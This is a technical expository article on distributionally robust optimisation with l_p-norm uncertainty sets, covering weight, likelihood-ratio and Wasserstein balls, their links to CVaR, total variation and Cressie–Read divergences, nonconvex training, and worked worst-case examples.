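# Distributionally robust optimisation with l_p-norm uncertainty sets for neural networks and other nonconvex losses

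## Background: training against the worst distribution near the data

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for choosing a decision, such as a model's parameters, when the probability distribution of future data is uncertain. Ordinary training fits the model to the distribution of the training data. The robust method considers a set of distributions around the training data and picks the parameters that do best under the worst of them. In machine learning, it is mainly used to protect against distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

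Ordinary training is also known as empirical risk minimisation. Given examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a loss $\ell(\theta; z)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

Every example has weight $1/n$, so a rare kind of example has little effect on the result. Suppose that 90 of 100 medical images come from one hospital and 10 from another. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on each image from the large hospital and 2.0 on each from the small one. Model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.6. The average loss is 0.29 for A and 0.42 for B, so empirical risk minimisation selects A. If the small hospital later supplies half the images, the average rises to 1.05 for A and 0.50 for B, even though each hospital's images are like those it supplied before.

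*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) gives the exact change in expected loss for two groups as the change in one group's share times the gap between the two groups' losses. For model A that is 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76, and for model B it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If a model's losses are nearly equal across groups, its expected loss therefore changes little when the mix changes.

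Real networks show such gaps. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, the majority groups made up 90% of the training data. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, scored about 66% averaged over groups and about 31% on the worst group.

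The bird experiment is harder than the hospital example in one respect, because the standard network classified every training image correctly, including those in the worst group. Its weakness appeared only on new images, so a worst case computed from training losses alone would have given little sign of it.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model can do worse in use than in training. One is overfitting, where future data follow the same distribution as the training data but the $n$ training examples represent it imperfectly. The other is distribution shift, where the distribution itself changes. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses both. Robust statistics deals with a different problem, corrupted training data. It tries to discount outliers with enormous losses, which a worst-case method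 tends to emphasise.

### The robust problem

The robust method replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; Z)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, which many papers call the ambiguity set. It is centred on the nominal distribution, usually the empirical distribution with weight $1/n$ on each training example. The radius sets how far the set extends from this centre. The robust loss for given parameters is the value of the inner maximum. At radius zero, the set contains only the nominal distribution, and the problem reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

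If the future distribution $Q$ lies in the set, the expected loss under $Q$ cannot exceed the robust loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the robust solution makes this bound as small as possible. The bound need not hold if $Q$ lies outside the set. A larger set covers more distributions, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that the model may then sacrifice performance to guard against implausible ones.

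In the hospital example, the robust choice of model depends on the radius. Suppose the set contains every mix in which the small hospital's share differs from 10% by at most $\Delta$. Both models do worst when the share rises by the full $\Delta$, which gives robust losses of $0.29 + 1.9\Delta$ for A and $0.42 + 0.2\Delta$ for B. Robust training therefore picks A, as ordinary training does, until $\Delta$ passes about 0.08, and then picks B. Duchi and Namkoong offer heuristics for choosing the set and its radius, but regard a general theory of how to choose them as an open question.

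### From an inventory problem to neural networks

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. In Scarf's problem, a retailer must order stock before seeing demand, knowing only its mean and variance. Scarf looked for the order with the best expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

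Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate Scarf's closed-form answer. Write $m$ for the mean, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\eta$ for one minus the ratio of cost to price. If unsold stock is worthless, the best order is

$$m + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},$$

unless $\eta$ falls below $\sigma^2/(m^2+\sigma^2)$, when the retailer should order nothing. With mean demand of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a cost of one fifth of the price, the formula gives 115. The worst distribution for that order takes only two values, 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. Critics have called such two-point demand unrealistic. Das and colleagues answer that the retailer uses the order quantity and not the worst-case distribution, and that the order is often sensible.

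Scarf's set also stays large however much data the retailer collects, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this weakness led Ben-Tal and co-authors in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, to use neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate. Later work extended the idea to sets based on the cost of moving probability mass.

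Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi later trained neural networks against small changes to their inputs in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). More recently, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used a neural network to predict credit default. The paper's uncertainty set combines moment constraints on the numerical features with a limit on how far the distribution of the categorical features can move.

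### l_p norms and the dual exponent

A neighbourhood needs a measure of distance, and the l_p norms supply a family of them. For a vector $v$ and an exponent $p \ge 1$,

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

Suppose three training examples each have weight 1/3, and their weights change by $v = (0.3, -0.1, -0.2)$. The l_1 norm of $v$ is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.6. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length, about 0.37. The l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.3. Limiting the l_∞ norm therefore caps the change to each weight but allows many weights to change at once, whereas limiting the l_1 norm caps the total change but allows a single example to receive all the added weight.

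The dual exponent $p^*$ satisfies $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$, or equivalently $p^* = p/(p-1)$. It pairs 1 with infinity, and 2 with itself. Hölder's inequality states that for any two vectors

$$\Big|\sum_i u_i v_i\Big| \le \|v\|_p \, \|u\|_{p^*}.$$

Suppose the three examples have losses 3, 2 and 1. The new weights raise the expected loss from 2 to 2.5. Because the changes in weight sum to zero, only the differences between losses matter, so one can subtract the average and work with $u = (1, 0, -1)$. Hölder's inequality then bounds the increase of 0.5 in three ways:

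| $p$ | Size of the weight change, $\|v\|_p$ | Dual norm of the losses, $\|u\|_{p^*}$ | Bound on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| ∞ | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

The inequality is tight, meaning that for every $u$ there is a $v$ of any chosen size that makes it an equality. If $v$ could be any vector with $\|v\|_p \le r$, the largest possible increase would therefore be exactly $r\|u\|_{p^*}$. The actual weights must also sum to one and stay nonnegative, which complicates the answer, but a limit on the weights in one norm still produces a penalty on the losses in the dual norm.

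### Nonconvex losses and stationary points

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The training loss of a neural network is generally not convex, even for a toy network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. For a single training example with input 1 and target 1, the squared loss is $(1 - w_1w_2)^2$. This loss is zero at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ but equals 1 at their midpoint $(0, 0)$, where a convex function would have to be zero or less.

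The gradient is also zero at that midpoint, which makes it a stationary point, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. The midpoint is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because the loss falls if both weights grow together and rises if they move in opposite directions.

For a convex function every stationary point is a global minimum. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) states the consequence: gradient descent reaches a global minimum of a convex function from any starting point, but in general only some stationary point of a nonconvex one. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, give the standard theorem. Suppose the gradient of $f$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and the step size is $1/\beta$. Gradient descent from $\theta_0$ then visits a point with gradient norm at most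 $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{\beta\,\big(f(\theta_0) - \min f\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

While the gradient norm exceeds $\varepsilon$, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so this limits the number of such steps, and the bound does not depend on the number of parameters. But it does not guarantee that the loss is low where the gradient becomes small, or that the gradient is small at the last step.

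Jin and colleagues prove that adding small random perturbations to gradient descent lets it escape saddle points where the loss curves downwards in some direction, with little extra computation, but it can still end at a poor local minimum. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the gradient norm sometimes rises towards the end of long training runs, so it can also be a poor signal of progress.

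A general algorithm that always finds the global minimum efficiently is unlikely to exist. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. They showed that deciding whether some finite-precision weights bring the training loss below a given threshold is NP-complete. This result concerns the hardest instances. Jin and colleagues observe that, in practice, the local minima that gradient methods find often do well on test data.

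A maximum of convex functions is convex, but when the loss is nonconvex, the robust objective typically is too, as *Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses* (2023) points out. The objective can also have kinks, because the worst distribution may switch abruptly as the parameters change, making the gradient jump. The theorem above assumes a smooth function, so it does not apply at a kink, where "stationary" also needs a careful definition.

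### Changing the weights or changing the inputs

The inner maximisation can be easy or hard, depending on what the uncertainty set allows to vary. If only the weights of the training examples change, the robust loss is

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i),$$

where $q$ ranges over the permitted weights. With $\theta$ fixed, the network enters only through $n$ numbers, its losses on the examples. The sum is linear in $q$ whether the network has ten parameters or ten billion. The weights within a given l_p distance of the nominal ones form a convex set, and maximising a linear function over a convex set involves no misleading local maxima. Sagawa and colleagues use the simplest case, in which the set contains every mixture of some predefined groups. The maximum of a linear function then lies at a corner of the set, so the robust loss is just the average loss of the worst group.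 All the nonconvexity is left to the outer minimisation over $\theta$.

If the set allows the inputs to change, the inner problem runs through the network itself. For one example with input $x$ and label $y$, a typical version is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y),$$

the problem behind adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs. As a function of $\delta$ this loss is generally nonconcave, and gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Two rectified linear units are enough to produce a loss of $\max(0, \delta) + 2\max(0, -\delta)$. Over the interval from −1 to 1, its largest value is 2, at the left end. Gradient ascent started slightly to the right of zero climbs to the right end and returns 1.

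Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks of rectified linear units. They also identify an easier case, in which the loss is smooth in the input and a strong enough penalty on moving the input makes the inner problem concave. Without such a condition, a search over inputs gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, so a network can look more robust than it is. When only the weights on the training examples change, the robust loss on the training set can be computed to any desired accuracy, even for a network that we cannot train to a global minimum.

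## What the l_p norm measures: weights, likelihood ratios or inputs

In a robust problem, an l_p norm can measure the change in the weights of the training examples, the deviation of likelihood ratios from one, or the distance that an input moves. The uncertainty set is called an l_p set in all three cases, but a radius of 0.1 can be very small in one and very large in another.

### Weights on the training examples

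The most literal l_p set limits the distance between two lists of probabilities. With $n$ training examples, it contains all weights $w$ that satisfy

$$w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1, \qquad \Big\|w - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\|_p \le r,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

In research on robust Markov decision processes, the l_p norm usually measures how far probabilities move from their nominal values. A Markov decision process models sequential decisions in which each action leads to a next state with some probability, and the robust version lets those probabilities vary within a set. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace norm-based sets in this field to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, place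 an l_p ball around the nominal probabilities of the next state. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) builds l_1 and l_∞ balls around a histogram, where each bin's nominal probability is the share of past observations that fell into it.

Clavier and colleagues require the weights to be nonnegative, a condition that some earlier work on robust decision processes dropped. Dropping it makes the worst case easier to compute, but the set then includes vectors that are not probabilities. For example, with 100 equally weighted examples, an l_1 radius of 0.4 lets a total weight of 0.2 move. If negative weights were allowed, all of the 0.2 could come from the example with the lowest loss, whose weight would fall from 0.01 to −0.19. If weights must be nonnegative, the 0.2 has to come from at least 20 examples.

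### Likelihood ratios and the size of the sample

The likelihood ratio $L(z)$ is how many times more likely $z$ is under the new distribution $Q$ than under the nominal distribution $P$. An l_p ball of ratios contains every $L \ge 0$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] = 1, \qquad \|L-1\|_{L^p(P)} = \big(\mathbb{E}_P|L-1|^p\big)^{1/p} \le \rho.$$

The condition on the mean keeps the total probability at one. The $L^p(P)$ norm averages over $P$, whereas the l_p norm of a vector sums over its entries, and this is the only difference between the two balls. On a sample with equal nominal weights, $L_i = n w_i$, so

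$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |n w_i - 1|^p\Big)^{1/p} = n^{1-1/p}\,\Big\|w - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\|_p.$$

The ball of weights with radius $r$ is therefore the ball of ratios with radius $\rho = n^{1-1/p}\, r$. The factor $n^{1-1/p}$ is 1 at $p = 1$, $\sqrt{n}$ at $p = 2$ and $n$ at $p = \infty$.

This factor matters a great deal for large samples. With $p = 2$, $r = 0.1$ and 4 examples, $\rho$ is 0.2, and the weight of a single example can rise from 0.25 to at most 0.34. With the same $p$ and $r$ but a million examples, $\rho$ is 100, and the ball contains a distribution that gives 100 examples a weight of 0.01 each and zero weight to the other 999,900. Someone who tunes $r$ on a small subset and keeps the same value for the full dataset will train against a far more extreme worst case.

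The hospital example shows the same effect for a given shift. The small hospital supplied 10% of the training images and 50% of the later ones, so each of its images became 5 times as likely and each of the remaining images 5/9 times as likely. The table gives the smallest radius at which the uncertainty set includes this shift.

| $p$ | $\rho$ | $r$ with 100 images | $r$ with 10,000 images | Largest weight that the ball allows on one of 100 images |
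|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.133 | 0.0133 | 0.14 |
| ∞ | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The shift and $\rho$ do not depend on the sample size, but $r$ has to fall as the sample grows unless $p = 1$. An l_1 ball large enough to include this shift would also allow 41% of the weight to fall on a single image, which is a problem if that image is mislabelled.

The conversion factor assumes equal nominal weights. If outcome $i$ has nominal probability $\pi_i$, the ratio norm is $\big(\sum_i \pi_i |w_i/\pi_i - 1|^p\big)^{1/p}$, and for $p > 1$ a given change in probability adds more to this norm when the outcome is rare. Moving 0.01 of probability between two histogram bins of 0.5 each gives $\rho = 0.02$ at $p = 2$, while moving it from a bin of 0.99 to a bin of 0.01 gives $\rho = 0.10$. The l_2 change in the probabilities themselves is 0.014 in both cases. The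 number of histogram bins stays fixed as observations accumulate, so the growth of $\rho$ with $n$ is mainly a problem for sets that put a weight on every training example.

How $\rho$ should depend on $n$ is a separate choice, determined by the purpose of the set. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed because they want protection against distribution shift, which more data from the old distribution will not remove. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) instead constructs a confidence interval for the best achievable expected loss when the distribution stays the same. At $p = 2$, a 95% interval needs $\rho = 1.96/\sqrt{n}$, or $r = 1.96/n$. For a million examples, $\rho$ is about 0.002, compared with 100 in the example above.

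*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) aims for a set that contains the whole true probability vector, a stricter goal than a valid interval for one number. The radius then comes from a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are outcomes. For ten outcomes, $\rho$ is about twice as large as in the interval of Duchi and colleagues.

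### CVaR, total variation and chi-squared

For three values of $p$, the ball of ratios is a set researchers already knew by another name. We can compare these sets on four training examples with losses 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3.

At $p = \infty$, every ratio must lie between $1 - \rho$ and $1 + \rho$. If $\rho \ge 1$, the lower limit has no effect, because ratios cannot be negative. The worst case then gives the ratio $1+\rho$ to the examples with the highest losses until the total probability reaches one, and gives zero to the rest. The robust loss is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha = 1/(1+\rho)$ of examples, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$. With $\rho = 1$, the four examples have a robust loss of 4.5, the average of 3 and 6.

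Duchi and Namkoong describe this set as containing exactly the subpopulations that make up a share of at least $\alpha$ of the nominal distribution $P$. If no ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$, then $P - \alpha Q$ is nowhere negative, so $P$ is a mixture of $Q$, with share $\alpha$, and a remainder. In the hospital example, $\rho = 4$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$. All 10 images from the small hospital plus 10 from the large one form a subpopulation of that size. The method does not require hospital labels for the images.

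If $\rho$ is below 1, the lower limit does have an effect, and every example keeps at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of its weight. Write $L = (1-\rho) + \rho M$. The conditions on $L$ then say that $M$ lies between 0 and 2 and has mean one, so $M$ ranges over the CVaR set at level 1/2. The robust loss is therefore

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \rho\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/2}(\ell).$$

For the four examples and $\rho = 0.5$, it is 3.75, halfway between 3 and 4.5. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) works with a wider family of such mixtures, in which the CVaR level can differ from 1/2. When $\rho$ is below 1, no group's share can double, so this set protects small groups poorly.

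At $p = 1$, the ball limits the total variation distance, which Kuhn and colleagues define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For two lists of weights, that event consists of the examples whose weights rose. The rises and falls cancel, so the rises make up half of the l_1 norm, and both $r$ and $\rho$ are twice the total variation distance. Write $\delta$ for half the radius. The worst case takes a probability of $\delta$ from the examples with the lowest losses and gives it to the one with the highest, so that the robust loss is

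$$(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\delta}(\ell) + \delta \max_i \ell_i.$$

With a radius of 0.2, a weight of 0.1 moves from the loss of 1 to the loss of 6, and the result is 3.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) lists total variation and the l_p norm as separate measures of discrepancy, but on a fixed set of examples they coincide at $p = 1$.

At $p = 2$, squaring the norm constraint gives $\mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^2 \le \rho^2$, a limit on the chi-squared divergence. Kuhn and colleagues define this divergence as $\mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^2$, while Duchi and Namkoong define it as half that. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong set the radius to 0.5, which means $\rho = 1$ for this divergence.

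### Norm balls and the Cressie–Read family

The chi-squared divergence belongs to the f-divergences, which have the form $\mathbb{E}_P[f(L)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Much of the theory of robust training deals with one family of them, the Cressie–Read divergences. For an order $p > 1$, the function is

$$f_p(t) = \frac{t^p - pt + p - 1}{p(p-1)}.$$

Since the mean of $L$ is one, the middle terms simplify when one takes the expectation:

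$$\mathbb{E}_P[f_p(L)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[L^p] - p + p - 1}{p(p-1)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[L^p] - 1}{p(p-1)}.$$

A Cressie–Read ball of radius $\tau$ is therefore the set of ratios with

$$\|L\|_{L^p(P)} \le c, \qquad c = \big(1 + p(p-1)\tau\big)^{1/p}.$$

*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020) states this equivalence and defines its uncertainty set directly through the norm. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) gives the sample version, in which the weights average one.

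So a Cressie–Read ball is also a norm ball, but centred at 0 instead of 1. At $p = 2$ the centre makes no difference, because $\mathbb{E}_P[L^2] = 1 + \mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^2$, and the two balls coincide when $\rho^2 = c^2 - 1 = 2\tau$. They also coincide at $p = \infty$ if $\rho \ge 1$ and $c = 1 + \rho$. For other exponents they generally differ. At $p = 1$ the ball around 0 doesn't restrict the likelihood ratio, since every ratio has an $L^1(P)$ norm of one. The Cressie–Read formula divides by zero at $p = 1$, and its limit as $p \to 1$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{E}_P[L \log L]$, not total variation.

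Two reweightings show how much the centre can matter at $p = 4$. The first raises the weights of half the examples by 50% and lowers the others by 50%. The second raises the weights of a tenth of the examples by 90% and lowers the others by 10%.

| Reweighting | $\lVert L-1\rVert_{L^4(P)}$ | $\lVert L\rVert_{L^4(P)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the examples up by 50%, half down by 50% | 0.500 | 1.265 |
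| A tenth up by 90%, the rest down by 10% | 0.506 | 1.173 |

The second is slightly further from the nominal distribution when the centre is 1, and clearly nearer when the centre is 0. Expanding the fourth power explains the reversal:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L^4] - 1 = 6\,\mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^2 + 4\,\mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^3 + \mathbb{E}_P(L-1)^4.$$

The ball around 1 limits only the last term, which depends mostly on the largest changes. The Cressie–Read ball also limits the squared changes, so moderate changes to many examples add up. When all the changes are small, the squared term dominates, and a Cressie–Read ball of any order is much like a chi-squared ball.

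The equivalence lets us use results for neural networks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an algorithm for Cressie–Read balls of order $1 < p \le 2$ and prove that it finds an approximate stationary point when the loss is smooth, bounded and nonconvex. Their result applies unchanged to the balls $\|L\|_{L^p(P)} \le c$ with the same $p$. At $p = 2$ it also covers the l_2 ball of weights, with $\tau = n r^2/2$.

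For exponents strictly between 1 and 2, the ball around 1 is not a Cressie–Read ball, but it fits inside one. Every $t \ge 0$ satisfies

$$t^p - 1 - p(t-1) \le |t-1|^p \qquad (1 < p \le 2).$$

Setting $t = L$ and taking expectations removes the term with $t - 1$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}_P[L^p] - 1 \le \rho^p$. The Cressie–Read ball of radius $\tau = \rho^p/\big(p(p-1)\big)$ therefore contains the l_p ball, and its robust loss is an upper bound on the l_p ball's robust loss. The bound can be loose. At $p = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the l_p ball allows half of the weights to rise by 10% while the others fall by 10%. The Cressie–Read ball allows a rise and fall of about 29%. For exponents above 2 the inequality reverses, so this argument fails. Zhang and colleagues exclude those exponents, for which the dual problem loses a smoothness property that their method needs.

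### Distances between inputs

In the third kind of set, the norm compares two inputs, for example two images as lists of pixel values. The set is a ball in the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving one distribution into another. With the order $k$ and a radius $\varepsilon$ in units of distance, a distribution $Q$ belongs to the ball if some plan for moving the nominal distribution into $Q$ satisfies

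$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - X'\|_p^k \le \varepsilon^k,$$

where the plan moves probability from $X$ to $X'$.

The order $k$, unlike the exponent $p$, determines how the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is shared across examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and order 1, every input can move by 0.1, or a tenth of them can move by 1 while the rest stay fixed. With order 2, that tenth can move by only about 0.32. With infinite order, no input can move by more than 0.1, as in adversarial training. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) uses this form, with an l_p ball around each input.

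The exponent $p$ determines how changes to different pixels of one image add up. If every pixel of a 1,000-pixel image becomes brighter by 0.01, the image moves by 0.01 in the l_∞ norm, by 0.32 in the l_2 norm and by 10 in the l_1 norm. The number of pixels plays the same role here as the number of examples did for weights, and a radius chosen for small images cannot simply be reused for large ones.

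The notation in this literature is confusing because many authors write $p$ for the order of the Wasserstein distance. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* does so and leaves the norm on the inputs open. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) writes the constraint as $\|V\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for a random displacement $V$. Here $\|V\|_p$ means $(\mathbb{E}|V|^p)^{1/p}$, so $p$ is again the order, although the constraint looks like an l_p ball of inputs. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) uses one exponent for the order and another for the norm, and proves that the order is irrelevant when the loss is linear in the uncertain vector. In that case only the mean of the distribution matters, and the Wasserstein ball reduces to an ordinary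 ball of the same radius around the nominal mean.

The norm occasionally applies to something other than weights, likelihood ratios or inputs. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the "l_p-norm ambiguity set" is a ball of parameters for the utility function, and no probability distribution changes.

### Which shifts each set contains

Balls of weights and balls of likelihood ratios only reweight the training sample, so neither allows any probability on an input missing from it. Such an input has a nominal probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. For $p > 1$, bounding the norm also leads to this restriction. If a new input had a tiny nominal probability $h$ and we raised it to a fixed $\delta > 0$, its ratio would be $\delta/h$. It would then add roughly $h(\delta/h)^p = \delta^p h^{1-p}$ to the $p$-th power of the norm, and this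 term grows without limit as $h$ shrinks to zero.

At $p = 1$ the same expression equals $\delta$, so the norm alone does not exclude new inputs. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the full total variation set, whose distributions can place probability anywhere, from a restricted set whose distributions stay on the nominal distribution's support. Most of the literature uses the restricted set. The full set would be hard to use with a neural network, since finding the worst case would require searching the entire input space for the largest loss.

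Reweighting sets are well suited to changes in the mix of examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of shift as new weights on the same data: changes in the proportions of subpopulations, in the frequency of inputs, or in the frequency of labels. The hospital example is a change in subpopulation proportions. But if the small hospital buys a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, no reweighting of the old images can reproduce the new ones, however large the radius.

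The limit is less strict if the nominal distribution is the true distribution behind the data instead of the sample. A ball of ratios then includes inputs that nobody has observed, provided the true distribution could produce them. For normal distributions, Mo and colleagues work out exactly which shifts such a ball contains. If the nominal distribution is standard normal and the new one differs only in its mean $\mu$, the new one lies in the ball $\|L\|_{L^p(P)} \le c$ when

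$$\|\mu\|_2^2 \le \frac{2\log c}{p-1}.$$

With $c = 20$, the mean can move by up to 2.45 standard deviations at $p = 2$ and 1.73 at $p = 3$. This maximum shift falls to zero as $p$ grows. At $p = \infty$ the ball is the CVaR set, which is well suited to changes in group proportions but contains no shifted normal distribution, however small the shift, because the likelihood ratio between the shifted and original distributions is unbounded in the tails.

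Mo and colleagues used the ball with $p = 2$ and $c = 20$ to learn a rule that assigns one of two treatments from two patient characteristics. They scored each rule by the average advantage of the treatment it chose over the other. On a test population whose mean had moved by more than two standard deviations, the ordinary rule scored 0.29, the robust rule 4.82 and the best possible linear rule 5.31. On the training population, the robust rule scored 0.63 and the ordinary rule 1.00.

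The robust rule was not guaranteed to outperform the ordinary rule on every distribution in the set. Across the shifted normal distributions tested, its shortfall from the best linear rule ranged from 85 percentage points smaller than the ordinary rule's to 37 points larger. When $c$ was chosen with the help of 50 observations from the new population, the robust rule's shortfall was at most 1.7 points larger than the ordinary rule's.

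A transport set easily covers the shift from the new scanner. If each of 1,000 pixels becomes brighter by 0.01, a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with the l_2 norm and a radius of 0.32 contains the shift. The same ball can miss the change in the hospitals' shares. Suppose that images from the two hospitals are an l_2 distance of 10 apart. Raising the small hospital's share from 10% to 50% means moving 40% of the probability that far, an average distance of 4. A radius of 0.32 lets only about 3% move that far. A radius of 4 would be enough, but it would also allow a brightness change of about 0.13 in every pixel of every image. If only the inputs can move, as in adversarial training, the label frequencies stay fixed, so no radius covers a change in the proportion of sick patients.

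## Finding the worst-case weights for given losses

With the network's parameters fixed, the robust loss is the largest weighted sum of its losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ over all permitted weights. Kuhn and colleagues call this inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". It can have a million unknown weights, but for l_p sets it reduces to a search over one or two numbers, and sometimes to a formula.

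### A formula that ignores non-negativity

Take the ball of weights with radius $r$. Keep the condition that the weights sum to one, but for now let them be negative. Write $v_i = w_i - 1/n$ for the change in each weight. Because the changes sum to zero, one can again subtract a constant $a$ from every loss, and Hölder's inequality gives, for every $a$,

$$\sum_i v_i \ell_i = \sum_i v_i(\ell_i - a) \le r\,\|\ell - a\mathbf{1}\|_{p^*}.$$

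The best of these bounds comes from the $a$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. At that $a$, a small move in either direction does not reduce the norm, and this is exactly the condition under which some $v$ both sums to zero and turns the inequality into an equality. The worst case is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i \;+\; r\,\min_{a}\,\|\ell - a\mathbf{1}\|_{p^*}.$$

*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) proves this formula for transition probabilities. An earlier version, which Clavier and colleagues attribute to Derman, Geist and Mannor, also dropped the requirement that the weights sum to one. Its penalty is $r\|\ell\|_{p^*}$. Adding 10 to every loss increases this penalty, even though it raises the weighted average by exactly 10 for any weights that sum to one.

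The penalty measures how spread out the losses are, and $p$ determines how:

- At $p = 1$, the best $a$ lies midway between the lowest and highest losses, and the penalty is $r$ times half the range.
- At $p = 2$, the best $a$ is the mean, and the penalty is $r\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation.
- At $p = \infty$, the best $a$ is a median, and the penalty is $r$ times the sum of absolute deviations from it.

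Four examples with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 have a mean loss of 2. A radius of $r = 0.1$ gives the following worst cases.

| $p$ | Best $a$ | Penalty | Robust loss | Weights on the losses 0, 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.200, 0.250, 0.250, 0.300 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 2.37 | 0.197, 0.223, 0.250, 0.330 |
| ∞ | 1 to 2 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.350, 0.350 |

None of these weights is negative, so the formula is exact. At $p = 1$, weight moves only from the example with loss 0 to the example with loss 5. At $p = 2$, each weight changes in proportion to its loss minus the mean loss, so the example with loss 2, which is the mean, keeps its weight. At $p = \infty$, that example gains as much weight as the one with loss 5, because both losses are in the upper half.

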